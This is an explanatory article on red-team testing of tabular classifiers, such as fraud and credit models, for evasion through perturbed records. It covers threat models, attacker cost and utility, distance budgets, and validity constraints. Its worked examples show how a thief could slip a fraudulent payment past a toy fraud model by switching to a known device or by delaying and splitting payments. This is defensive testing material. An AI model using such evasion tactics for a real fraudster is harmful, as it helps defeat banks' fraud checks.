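# Testing classifiers for evasion by perturbing individual records

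## What the test does and what it looks for

Banks, insurers and network operators use classifiers to make many routine decisions. These programs sort cases into classes such as "fraudulent" and "legitimate". One way to test a classifier is to take a single case that it gets right, change one or more of the values and look at the new prediction. A fraudulent payment that is still fraudulent after the change should stay flagged. If the classifier now labels it legitimate, a fraudster could make the same change to avoid detection.

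The test applies to structured, or tabular, data. Each row, or record, describes one case, such as a payment, a loan application or a network connection. Each column holds one feature of the case, such as an amount, a date or a type of device. A perturbation is a deliberate change to one or more of those values. The test looks mainly for perturbations that produce a wrong decision in the attacker's favour, but it can also find the opposite fault, a prediction that does not change when the facts behind the record have changed.

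### From a record to a decision

A decision model works on numbers computed from the case. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline feature transformation*, a chapter of an online textbook, shows a typical way to compute them for payments. The time of the payment becomes two yes-or-no columns, one for weekends and one for the night. The customer's identity becomes a count of payments and an average amount over the last 1, 7 and 30 days.

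The model combines these features into a score, which is compared with a threshold to reach a decision. The payment company Stripe's fraud tool scores payments from 0 to 100. According to Stripe's documentation page *Supported attributes*, a score of 65 or more counts as elevated risk and 75 or more as the highest risk, unless the user changes these thresholds. The example payment in Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* scored 92, and Stripe blocked it without sending it to the card network.

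A made-up payment model, small enough to work out by hand, makes this concrete. It adds up points:

Points = 10 + 0.02 × amount + 0.01 × sum24 + 25 × new_device + 5 × n24 − 0.05 × account_age_days

The bank flags a payment at 60 points or more. Here sum24 is the total paid from the account in the last 24 hours and n24 is the number of payments in that time, and both include the payment under review. The feature new_device is 1 if the account has never used the device before and 0 otherwise. Now suppose a thief has got into an account and makes this payment:

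| Feature | Value | Points per unit | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | | 10 |
| amount | 900 | 0.02 | 18 |
| sum24 | 1,400 | 0.01 | 14 |
| new_device | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| n24 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| account_age_days | 100 | −0.05 | −5 |
| Total | | | 77 |

The bank flags it, correctly.

The weights are invented, but the features are plausible. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Real-world data* describes a small decision tree trained on a week of real payments. Its main fraud pattern combined a recently compromised payment terminal with a customer who had made 14 or more payments in the previous 24 hours. Such frequent payments can indicate fraud because fraudsters tend to use a stolen card as often as they can before it stops working. The made-up model is less realistic in being linear, which means that each unit of a feature always adds the same number of points. Many deployed fraud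 models are tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, as Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) note in *FraudBench*, a benchmark for attacks on fraud and credit models.

### Evasion and its neighbours

The thief's payment is 17 points above the threshold, a distance that Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call the gap. Because the bank also flags payments that score exactly 60, the thief has to lower the score by more than 17 points. Changing new_device from 1 to 0 is enough by itself. If the thief pays from a device already used with the account, such as the victim's phone, the payment scores 52 and goes through, although it is just as fraudulent.

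Evasion means getting a deployed model to give the decision an attacker wants by changing the input rather than the model. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) express this in symbols in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*. A model gives each record x a score f(x) between 0 and 1, and its prediction F(x) is 1 if the score exceeds 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The attacker starts with a record x that belongs to one class and searches the changed versions within reach for a record x* where F(x*) is the other class. The attack succeeds if the attacker finds such a record.

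In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model's parameters, so the model is already wrong when it goes into service. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also places poisoning at the training stage and evasion at deployment. A random data error, such as a mistyped amount, alters a record too, but nobody chose the change for its effect on the score. Drift is a gradual change in the cases themselves, as when customers start making more small payments by phone, and it would happen whether or not the model existed.

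The difference from drift matters because a common response to drift is to retrain on newer data. As Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), learning methods built for drift allow for data that changes over time, but not for changes that depend on the classifier, which are the kind an attacker makes. A bank that retrains on last month's frauds gets a model fitted to what thieves did against the old model.

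The tabular foundation model, a recent kind of model, blurs the line between training and deployment. It reads labelled example rows along with the record it has to classify, and needs no separate training on them. The attack in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) plants a link between a trigger and a label in those example rows, so the poisoning takes place at prediction time. Poisoning can still be distinguished from evasion by whether the attacker altered the example rows or the record being classified.

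### Why accuracy on held-out data misses it

Developers normally judge a classifier by training it on some of their labelled records and counting its errors on the rest. This method assumes that records arriving after deployment follow the same distribution as the ones the developers collected, which Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) call stationarity in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*. Cross-validation, which splits the data several times, only resamples the same collection. An adaptive attacker deliberately breaks the assumption. In the payment example, the frauds in the held-out records come from people who had never faced this model. Even if the model caught all of them, its accuracy would not measure how well it detects a thief who switches to the victim's phone.

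An early experiment on images shows that distortions found by a search can cause far more errors than random noise. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained three small networks to read handwritten digits, and each misread about 2% of the test images. For each network, they then searched for slight distortions of the same images that would change its answer. Each network misread every image distorted against it, while random noise of about the same size left the error rates at 2.2% to 2.6%. The size of the distortions therefore does not explain the errors, and adding random noise to a test set is a poor substitute for a search.

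Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that the harmful inputs are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely spread that one lies close to virtually every test case. They said they did not know how often such inputs occur. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have the same problem, so the complexity of neural networks does not explain it.

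Accuracy is also misleading when the class of interest is rare. In one of the card-payment datasets that Zeng and colleagues use, 0.17% of the payments are fraudulent, so a model that labelled every payment legitimate would be right 99.83% of the time. A better measure of performance on ordinary data fixes this problem, but it still doesn't show how a model performs under attack. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) compare two hypothetical classifiers. One is more accurate without an attack but becomes less accurate than the other as the attack gets stronger, so a developer who compared them only on clean data would pick the one more vulnerable to attack.

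### How the field got here

The first systematic work concerned spam. Spammers were adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues modelled this as a game in which each changed feature carries a penalty, and the attacker alters a message only if getting it through is worth more than the total penalty. Their attacker knew everything about the filter. A year later, Lowd and Meek assumed an attacker who could only submit messages and see whether the filter accepted them. Starting from one flagged and one accepted example, this attacker changes features one at a time until the filter's decision flips, then uses the results to work out the weights. Lowd and Meek proved that for linear classifiers with continuous features, a manageable number of queries is enough to find an evading input with close to the lowest possible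 penalty.

Szegedy and colleagues then found the same weakness in image classifiers and called the altered inputs "adversarial examples". Research shifted so heavily to images that many later papers dated the whole field from 2014, a mistake that Biggio and Roli set out to correct. According to Kireev and colleagues, mathematical distances between the original and the altered input largely replaced the costs used in the spam papers. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) brought tabular data back as a subject in its own right, with the example of a loan applicant who enters false information to get past a bank's model. On credit datasets, its attack changed a neural network's decision about 95% of the time, and 86% of the time on the hardest dataset. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning via a Systematic Literature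 Review* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies and credits Ballet and colleagues with first drawing attention to the problem. A spam filter of 2004 also took a row of features as input, so that credit is a little generous.

### What counts as a small change

Image researchers could define an attack as a small change that flips the prediction because "small" has a clear meaning for images. Every pixel measures the same kind of quantity on the same scale, and if no pixel changes by more than a little, the picture looks the same. A single limit on the size of the change therefore restricts the attacker and also guarantees that the correct answer stays the same.

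Tabular data has no such number. Kireev and colleagues give the example of a $200 payment from an Android phone. It is unclear whether changing the amount to $201, or the phone to an iPhone, counts as imperceptible. A bank also has reason to worry about perceptible changes, since a thief gains more by getting $2,000 through than $200. Dyrmishi and colleagues add a case in which a small change can also alter the correct answer. Changing an applicant's employment status from "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one column, but a lender may rightly refuse the loan as a result.

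The payment model has the same problem. Taking 1 off the amount lowers the score by 0.03 points, 0.02 through `amount` and 0.01 through `sum24`, which includes this payment. Switching to a known device lowers it by 25 points, as much as taking about 833 off the amount. Judging whether the switch is a bigger change than taking 1 off the amount, or 833, requires knowledge about phones and thieves that the two columns don't contain.

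Researchers have tried to build a usable distance anyway. Ballet and colleagues weighted each column by how closely an expert would probably check it, so that a false number of pets counts for less than a false salary. To run the experiment, though, they treated whole-number columns as continuous and dropped unordered categories, such as device type. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a testing tool that keeps these categories. It stores each one as a set of 0-or-1 columns, so a switch between categories always counts as two changed positions, whether the switch is easy or nearly impossible in practice. This is workable, but someone has chosen how much a change of device counts relative to a change in a sum of money, and the result depends on that choice. Kireev and colleagues propose replacing distance with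 what the change costs the attacker.

Limiting the distance between the original and altered records also doesn't rule out records that could not exist. Zeng and colleagues attacked a neural network trained on Lending Club loans, where the monthly instalment follows by formula from the loan amount, the interest rate and the term. When they searched without enforcing such rules and discarded the impossible records afterwards, an average of 3.7 valid records with a changed prediction remained. When they enforced the rules during the search and altered only the fields a borrower can influence, the average was 2,832.3 under the same distance limit. The first figure makes the model look nearly safe because that attack searched almost entirely among impossible loans.

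### The steps of the test

Security teams have often worked reactively: an attacker finds a way through, the team studies the new attack and updates the classifier. Biggio and Roli recommend playing both sides before deployment, with the designer simulating the likely attacks and repairing what they expose. For a model that decides on records, the work goes in this order:

1. State the attacker. For the payment model this is a thief inside someone else's account who wants the payment to go through; the tester writes down what the thief can change and what the thief knows about the model.
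2. Build valid records, meaning changed records that could really occur. If the amount falls from 900 to 800, sum24 has to fall from 1,400 to 1,300.
3. Fix the correct prediction for each changed record, without consulting the model under test. The payment from the victim's phone is still theft, so "flag" is still correct.
4. Search among the valid records for ones that get the wrong decision. With five features a person can do this on paper, but with several hundred it takes an algorithm.
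5. Measure how often the search succeeds, over many starting records and not just one.
6. Repair the weakness, for example by retraining the model on the records that got through.
7. Retest with a new search against the repaired model. Replaying the old records is not enough, because a thief who finds one route closed will look for another.

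## Stating who the attacker is and what changes cost

A thief holding the victim's phone can make payments that a thief with only a stolen password cannot, so a test of the payment model gives different results for each. Security engineers call the description of the assumed attacker a threat model. It covers what the attacker wants, what they can change and find out, and what other obstacles they face.

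### The choices to write down

The attacker's goal determines which records the test starts from. The thief wants a fraud labelled legitimate, so the test starts from frauds that the model flags, since the others already get through. Someone who wanted honest payments blocked would start from legitimate ones, and a test built around the thief would not show whether that attack works.

The mutable features come next. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on card-fraud detection, divides a payment's features into three groups: those the fraudster controls, such as the amount; those the fraudster knows but cannot change, such as the card number; and those the fraudster does not know, such as the card's payment history. The thief in the running example is inside the account and can read its history. Someone with a cloned card could not, so they could not calculate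 `sum24` or the score even with a copy of the model's weights.

Zeng and colleagues measured how much an attack's success depends on which features the attacker can change. They attacked neural networks with a search that enforced the main validity rules but could alter any field, then repeated it with only the fields a real attacker could influence. On IEEE-CIS, a dataset of online payments, the restriction cut the average number of valid records with a changed prediction from 93.7 to 4.3, because the model relied largely on features the attacker could not influence. On the Lending Club loans, the number rose by more than a third. A restriction cannot create new ways to evade a model, so the rise must come from the search. About 22% of the altered loans broke some validity rule without the restriction, and none did with it.

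An attacker may have full access to the model (white-box) or see only its outputs (black-box). NIST calls the cases in between grey-box, such as when an attacker knows the features but not the weights. Some black-box attackers see a score, while others see only the decision. A thief at an online checkout, for example, learns only whether the payment went through. In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) still evaded a range of tabular models more than 90% of the time using decisions alone.

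Researchers disagree somewhat about which level of attacker knowledge to test. NIST studies white-box attacks because they show how a system holds up in the worst case. Lunghi and colleagues accept that a skilled fraudster could in principle steal the weights, but doubt that anyone could do so often enough to threaten a card system, especially as the weights change over time. They assume a fraudster who knows how the system computes its features and not much more. Both positions are reasonable. A white-box search is better at showing whether a weakness exists, while a restricted search gives a better idea of how easily a real fraudster would find it.

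A tester can query the model for free, but an attacker usually can't. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, write the attacker's bill as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total and Q_flagged count all queries and flagged queries, c₀ is the small cost of any query, and c_flagged is the much larger cost of setting off the system, such as a suspended account. In the decision-only attacks on images that they measured, at least half of the queries were flagged. Their redesigned attacks reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though some needed hundreds of times more unflagged ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that unflagged queries are not free either when an attack needs millions of them. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are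 plenty to alert a defender. Card fraud is harsher still, because the fraudster has no practice queries. As Lunghi and colleagues point out, every attempt is a real payment, and a failed one can cost the fraudster the card.

The model is also rarely the only check. In the system that Lunghi and colleagues describe, a payment passes only if both the model and a set of hand-written rules accept it, so a tester who attacks the model alone will find some evasions that the rules would stop. Human investigators see only the few payments that the system ranks as most suspicious, so a fraud that gets past the automatic checks does not have to look normal to a person.

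For the payment model, the tester might write:

| Choice | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Decision wanted | A fraudulent payment goes through |
| Records attacked | Frauds that the model flags, such as the 77-point payment |
| Mutable features | `amount` and `new_device` directly; `sum24` and `n24` only through the size and timing of payments; `account_age_days` not at all |
| What the thief sees | The account's payment history, and whether each payment goes through |
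| Attempts | Until the first flagged payment, when the bank freezes the account |
| Other checks | No separate rules; staff look only at flagged payments |

The tester has the weights, so they can still search with full access. They can then use the table to help judge which of the resulting evasions this thief could have found.

### Cost, gain and utility

Kireev and colleagues specify what each change costs the attacker and what the attacker gains in return. This replaces a list of mutable features, which treats every permitted change as equally easy.

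Kireev and colleagues' framework starts from a record x of class y. The feasible set 𝓕(x, y) contains every altered record that the attacker could produce from x. The script letter distinguishes it from F(x), the model's prediction. The thief's set includes the same payment with a smaller amount and the same payment made from the victim's phone, but no payment from an older account. The framework does not require altered records to keep their true label.

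The cost c(x, x\*) is what the attacker spends to turn x into x\*, and it is zero if nothing changes. In their experiments the costs of changing separate features simply add up. The gain g(x\*) is what the attacker receives if the altered record gets the wanted decision. Utility is the difference:

u(x\*) = g(x\*) − c(x, x\*)

From these quantities they define two kinds of attacker. A cost-bounded attacker has the same budget ε for every record, and succeeds if some x\* in 𝓕(x, y) satisfies

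F(x\*) ≠ y and c(x, x\*) ≤ ε

A utility-bounded attacker wants a profit of at least τ from each record:

F(x\*) ≠ y and g(x\*) − c(x, x\*) ≥ τ

If the attacker cannot change the gain, the profit condition becomes c(x, x\*) ≤ g(x) − τ, so each record has its own spending limit. Suppose the thief only wants to avoid a loss, so τ is 0. The thief can then spend up to $5,000 to get a $5,000 payment through, but would lose $10 by spending $40 to disguise a $30 payment. A fixed budget of $50 would wrongly rule out a $60 disguise for the large payment and count the $40 disguise for the small one as a success.

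In the running example, suppose access to a known device costs the thief $40. The payment then scores 52 and goes through, for a utility of 900 − 40 = $860. Alternatively, the thief keeps the new device and cuts the amount to $300. This lowers `sum24` to 800 and the score to 59, so the payment just gets through, for a utility of $300. A plain success rate counts each evasion as one success, although using the known device is worth almost three times as much to the thief.

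The tester can record the smaller payment as a gain of $300 at no cost, or as a gain of $900 at a cost of $600 in money forgone. The utility is the same, but a cost-bounded attacker with $50 to spend can afford the change only if it is recorded the first way. The first way seems more natural here, since the thief does not need to have $600 to make the change.

Utility per record can still understate what a change is worth. Once the $300 payment has gone through, the account has used the thief's device, so `new_device` is 0 for the next payment. A second payment of $600 on the same day scores 51. The thief gets the whole $900 through in two payments without paying for access to a device.

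Unlike a distance, a cost can depend on direction. Switching from the thief's own device to a known one costs $40, and switching back costs nothing. It can also depend on the starting point. Kireev and colleagues model a loan applicant who raises a credit score by paying someone with excellent credit to share it, a practice known as piggybacking. They assume that each round costs $10,000 and moves the score halfway to its maximum of 1, so going from a score s to a higher score s′ costs

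10,000 × log₂((1 − s) / (1 − s′))

Going from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first step is five times as large. They offer this as an illustration, because nobody outside the credit agencies knows exactly how the scores work.

Kireev and colleagues argue that the defender needs only a lower bound on the cost of each change, so a bank can run the test without knowing exactly what thieves pay. If the assumed cost of every change is at or below the true cost, the test includes every attack the real attacker can afford, and a model that withstands every attack in the test also withstands the real attacker. Suppose the test assumes that a known device costs $40. If the device really costs $70, the test errs on the safe side, but if it really costs $5, a test with a $30 budget misses the attack. For the same reason, the tester should err on the high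 side when estimating the attacker's gain and budget.

### Experiments on bots, payments and loans

Kireev and colleagues tried the framework on three datasets, setting costs from darknet prices and rough guesses about effort. The table also gives average accuracy for ordinary models and for models that this attacker cannot influence because they were trained with every mutable feature set to zero.

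| Dataset | Task | Assumed costs | Gain | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, mutable features zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | Spot bots among about 3,400 accounts | $0.025 to $2, depending on the type of activity | Number of followers | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| IEEE-CIS | Spot fraud among about 600,000 payments | Device type $0.10, email domain $0.20, card type $20 | Payment amount | 75.5% | 68.5% |
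| HomeCredit | Predict repayment for about 300,000 applicants | $0.10 to $1,000 for most features, $10,000 per step for credit scores | Loan amount | 68.0% | 55.6% |

Dropping the features that a bot's owner can buy barely lowers accuracy on TwitterBot, so no cleverer defence is needed there. On the other two datasets, doing the same lowers accuracy considerably.

The attacker could see the model's score and repeatedly made the change that moved it furthest per dollar. On IEEE-CIS, the attack succeeded on 45% of records with a $10 budget and 57% with $30, averaged over a logistic regression, a tree ensemble and a neural network. When the attacker instead had to at least break even, the attack succeeded on 56%. On TwitterBot, the attack succeeded on 80% of records with a $1,000 budget, but only 22% of records had an evasion that paid for itself. The 22% figure depends on valuing each follower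 at a dollar, which is a crude estimate. Even so, reporting only the 80% would badly overstate the threat from bot owners motivated by money.

The profits varied as much as the success rates. Nearly every record yielded an evasion against the neural network on IEEE-CIS, worth $125 on average. The average on HomeCredit was between $400,000 and $600,000, because the gain is counted as the entire loan. That assumption fits an applicant who intends to disappear with the money, but it greatly overstates the gain for one who intends to repay.

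Kireev and colleagues then trained models on altered records to make the models harder to evade. One defence assumed that the attacker had a fixed budget and protected every record equally. The other set a separate spending limit for each record, based on what the attacker stood to gain from it. The equal-protection defence worked against attackers with a fixed budget unless the defender had greatly underestimated that budget. On IEEE-CIS, it also worked against profit-seeking attackers.

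On HomeCredit, equal protection brought little improvement over an undefended model, and training against a $4,000 budget raised the attacker's profit. The size of the loans may be the reason, since someone who stands to gain several hundred thousand dollars will readily spend more than $4,000. The defence based on gain did much better. A version that protected only loans above $1 million reduced the attack's success rate by 40% without lowering accuracy. Defences of this kind also gave some protection against attackers with a fixed budget, so Kireev and colleagues recommend them when the attacker's aim is unknown.

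These results show a limit of the lower-bound argument. Assuming that attacks are cheap is safe, but it can lead to a defence that loses too much accuracy. On IEEE-CIS, training against a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that zeroing the three mutable features was the better choice. Kireev and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the defender has to estimate the attacker's costs, budget and gains.

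They also treat gain more narrowly than the definition allows. In the main experiments, the attacker could not change the gain. In an extra experiment on IEEE-CIS, the attacker could raise the payment amount, but each extra dollar of gain cost a dollar, which cancelled the benefit. Even with this charge, stricter training no longer reliably gave better protection. A thief spending someone else's money pays no such charge. In the running example, a known device lowers the score enough for the thief to raise the payment from $900 to $1,166 and still pass, for a utility of $1,126.

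### Distance budgets and the case for keeping them

Many tabular attacks use no costs at all and limit the distance between x and x′ instead, usually with an Lp distance:

‖x′ − x‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

L1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes, L2 is the straight-line distance, L∞ is the largest single change, and L0 is the number of features that changed. The attacker may use any altered record within a distance ε of the original.

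The features need a common scale first, since otherwise a change of 600 in `amount` dwarfs a switch in `new_device` from 1 to 0. Suppose that the tester divides each change by the feature's range, taking `amount` to run from 0 to 5,000 and `sum24` from 0 to 10,000. The thief's two options then compare as follows:

| | Known device | Amount cut to $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 52 | 59 |
| Utility | $860 | $300 |
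| L0 | 1 | 2 |
| L1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| L2 | 1 | 0.13 |
| L∞ | 1 | 0.12 |

An L∞ budget of 0.15 permits the smaller payment but excludes the thief's preferred option, the known device. Raising the budget to 1 permits the device, but it also permits any payment amount. Weighting the features does not necessarily help. Kazoom and colleagues weight each feature by its influence on the prediction, so a change to an influential feature counts as large even if it is easy to make.

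Another problem with large distance budgets is that random noise can also evade the classifier. In one network traffic experiment in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, with an L∞ budget of 0.5 on standardised features, the attack evaded a tree ensemble 64.7% of the time, and random noise of the same size did so 26.1% of the time. The experiment allowed every feature to change, so these figures describe the model's sensitivity and do not show that anyone could send traffic with those values.

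Distances remain in use partly because costs take work to set. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, object that someone has to set dollar costs by hand for every new domain. Their attack computes a substitute from the data. It limits each numeric change to a share of the feature's range, 1/30 in most of their experiments, and then tries to change as few features as possible. They use the range limit to approximate how much effort each change takes, and the number of changed features to approximate how many different kinds of effort the attacker has to make. With the ranges above, this would limit a change in `amount` to about $167 and exclude the $300 payment. If the tester declares `new_device` a category, the range limit does not apply to it, and switching to the known device counts as a single change. That is closer to the thief's ranking, though the method would treat switching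 device and switching weekday as equally hard.

The other practical argument is that a shared budget lets researchers rank models and attacks on the same data without first agreeing on what each change costs the attacker. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark of neural networks for tabular data, keeps to L2 because it is well established, and because nobody had compared the proposed alternatives with one another or with human judgement. Zeng and colleagues use an L∞ budget of 0.1 for all their datasets, and describe it as a stress test rather than a model of what attacks cost. Comparisons between datasets are less reliable. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) warns that even the number of changed features is only meaningful within one dataset, because datasets have different numbers of features.

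Distance is also arguably a measure of stealth, which matters where people review the cases that a model accepts. *TabAttackBench* (2025) includes closeness to the original record among its measures of how imperceptible an attack is. But a loan officer has never seen the original application and can only judge whether the altered one makes sense, so even a small change could attract attention. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a slightly raised income that no longer fits the applicant's job or declared expenses.

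Kireev and colleagues suggest including the risk of detection in the gain instead. If reviewers caught and reversed one in ten payments above $500, the expected gain from the $900 payment would fall to $810, and its utility after paying for the device would fall to $770. The $300 payment would not be reviewed, so its value would not change.

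## Building changed records that could exist

Suppose the thief cuts the payment from $900 to $300 and still pays from the new device. The tester has to turn this into a row of numbers, and it is easy to get the row wrong. `sum24` has to fall with the amount, from 1,400 to 800. The table shows the correct row and two faulty ones, all with a new device and an account 100 days old:

| Changed record | `amount` | `sum24` | `n24` | Points | Decision |
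|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount cut, `sum24` recomputed | 300 | 800 | 3 | 59 | Goes through |
| Amount cut, `sum24` left alone | 300 | 1,400 | 3 | 65 | Flagged |
| Amount kept, `sum24` and `n24` set to 0 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 48 | Goes through |

The first row shows a real weakness. A tester who forgets to update `sum24` gets the second row instead and misses the weakness. The third row wrongly suggests that a $900 payment from a new device can get through. Every payment counts towards its own totals, so `sum24` must be at least 900 here and `n24` at least 1. With those minimum values, the payment scores 62 and the bank still flags it.

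### Four kinds of rule

To avoid such mistakes, the tester needs the rules that real records obey, in a form a program can check. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, sort these rules into four kinds. Immutability rules list the features the attacker cannot change. Type rules specify whether a feature is continuous, a whole number or a category. Bounds give a feature's lowest and highest values, and relation rules specify how the values of different features must fit together.

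All four kinds fit into a small language from Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*. Its building blocks are numeric expressions, written ψ:

ψ := c | f | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | xᵢ

An expression can be a constant c, the value f of a feature in the changed record, the value xᵢ of a feature in the original record, or two expressions joined by ⊕, which stands for +, −, × or ÷. A rule, written ω, then has one of four forms:

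ω := ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | ψ₁ ⪰ ψ₂ | f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ}

The first two join rules with "and" or "or". The third compares two expressions, where ⪰ stands for any of <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >. The last restricts a feature to a list of values. For the payment, with a small zero marking values from the original record, the tester might write:

| Kind | Rule |
|---|---|
| Immutability | `account_age_days = account_age_days₀` |
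| Type | `new_device ∈ {0, 1}` |
| Bounds | `amount > 0 ∧ amount ≤ 5,000` |
| Bounds | `n24 ≥ 1` |
| Relation | `sum24 ≥ amount` |
| Relation | `sum24 = sum24₀ − amount₀ + amount` |

The last rule shows why the language needs the original values. The faulty row with `amount` at 300 and `sum24` at 1,400 satisfies every other rule in the table. It could describe a payment from another account whose earlier payments totaled $1,100. This account's earlier payments totaled $500, which a program can learn only from the original record.

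Rules that refer to original values can also limit changes to one direction. In a botnet traffic dataset that Simonetto and colleagues used, the attacker can add network connections but not remove them, so the new count must be at least the old one. If-then rules can be written with "or". For example, the rule that a web address containing "http" must also contain a slash becomes "the count of http is 0, or the count of slashes is above 0".

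The number of rules varies widely between datasets. For a version of the Lending Club loan data with 47 features, Simonetto and colleagues wrote 94 bounds and ten relations and treated 19 features as immutable. For the botnet data, which has 756 features, they found 360 relations and 324 immutable features. For a set of malware files with 24,222 features, they wrote only seven relations. Those features may be nearly independent, or the list may be far from complete, and a tester could not determine which from the list alone.

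Many published attacks enforce only some of the rules. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies and found that 44 dealt with the feasibility of the changed records in some way. Of the 53, 38 enforced structural rules, which cover types and bounds, 33 respected immutability, and 28 respected relations between features. Only 13 did all three. Some datasets may have few relations worth enforcing, but relations are also the hardest rules to write down, and both mistakes in the payment example involve them.

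### Penalties and repairs

A program that answers only "valid" or "invalid" gives a search little to go on, because a record that is a cent out gets the same answer as one that is wildly wrong. Simonetto and colleagues therefore translate each rule into a penalty, a number that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows as the record moves away from obeying it:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
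| ψ₁ ≤ ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂) |
| ψ₁ = ψ₂ | the absolute difference between ψ₁ and ψ₂ |
| f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ} | the distance from f to the nearest listed value |
| ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | the sum of the two penalties |
| ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | the smaller of the two penalties |

For example, the rule that a payment cannot exceed the day's total, `amount ≤ sum24`, has the penalty max(0, `amount` − `sum24`). The row with `sum24` at 0 gets max(0, 900 − 0) = 900, and the correct row gets max(0, 300 − 800) = 0. The row where the tester forgot to update `sum24` also gets 0 for this rule, but the equation for `sum24` gives it a penalty of 1,400 − 800 = 600.

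The sum of the penalties for all the rules is zero only for a valid record, and a search algorithm can reduce this sum while it tries to change the prediction. The features need a common scale, as they do for distances, so Simonetto and colleagues scale each one from 0 to 1.

If a rule gives a formula for a feature, the program can simply apply it. This is a repair: whenever a rule has the form f = ψ, the program works out ψ from the rest of the record and overwrites f. For the payment it computes 1,400 − 900 + 300 and sets `sum24` to 800. For the Lending Club loans, the monthly instalment I follows from the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

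I = L × R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If the attack cuts the loan to $9,000, the repair changes the instalment to $298.93. A penalty alone would measure the $33.21 error, but the search would have to find the correct instalment by trial.

The inequality `sum24 ≥ amount` doesn't determine which of the two features a repair should change. Even with an equation, the program can solve for the wrong feature. Someone who changes `sum24` and then calculates the `amount` that fits has assumed that the thief can edit a total in the bank's database. Repairs should therefore start from the fields the attacker controls and recompute the ones the bank derives from them. When one computed feature depends on another, as the ratio of this payment to the day's total does, the program has to compute the total first.

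The timing of the repair also matters. Simonetto and colleagues first ran a standard gradient attack that ignored the rules, then used a solver to look for valid records close to the results. On the botnet data, the attack turned every starting record into one that fooled a neural network, but none of the resulting records were valid. After the solver step, all the records were valid but none fooled the network. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* describes a search that instead repairs the record after every step, so the next step starts from values that are already consistent with each other.

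### From the real case to the numbers

The rules are needed because the attacker acts on real objects, such as payments, loan applications or web pages, while the model takes rows of numbers as input. Researchers call the set of possible objects the problem space and the set of possible rows the feature space. A feature map, written φ, turns each object into a valid row, but many rows correspond to no real object. Ben-Tov and colleagues give the example of a web page where 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites, which is impossible even though each percentage is possible on its own.

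A tester can avoid this by working in the problem space, which means changing the real object and then computing its row. The row is then valid by construction, and there is no list of rules to get wrong. Simonetto and colleagues object that this requires transformations designed for each domain and takes more computation than editing numbers. The objection is serious for malware, because the tester has to alter a program without breaking it. It is weaker for payments, because a raw payment has only a few fields and the bank already has code that computes the rest of the row.

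Payments are difficult because many of their features also summarise other payments. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023), Melo, Bravo and colleagues at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software, tackled this for a card-fraud model with about 250 engineered features, which are computed from the raw fields. Their method changes only raw fields, such as the amount, the time or the card, and then carries each change through to the engineered features.

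Sums are easy to update. If a card's total for the last hour is 1,200 and the attacker cuts the current payment from 100 to 50, the new total is 1,150. Some raw fields have to change together. When the attacker switches to another stolen card, the method replaces all the card's details with those of a different card in the data and resets the number of recent payments on the card to 1.

Changing a payment's time is harder, because it alters which payments fall within the window. Melo and colleagues explain that a tester cannot avoid this problem by editing the count directly. To raise a card's 24-hour count from 5 to 12, someone would have to move other payments into the window, which would change other totals that include them.

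The running example shows the same thing on a small scale. Say that the two earlier payments were $300 at 9 a.m. and $200 at noon, and that the thief pays the $900 at 3 p.m. The thief could also wait:

| Time of the $900 payment | `sum24` | `n24` | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 p.m. | 1,400 | 3 | 77 |
| 10 a.m. the next day | 1,100 | 2 | 69 |
| 1 p.m. the next day | 900 | 1 | 62 |

Delaying the payment by up to a day gives only these three pairs of values. If a search treated `sum24` and `n24` as two free numbers, it would spend nearly all its time on pairs the thief cannot produce. Holding them fixed would miss a good attack, in which the thief waits until 1 p.m. and cuts the amount to $830. That payment scores just under 60 and goes through, and it is far larger than the $300 that gets through on the first day.

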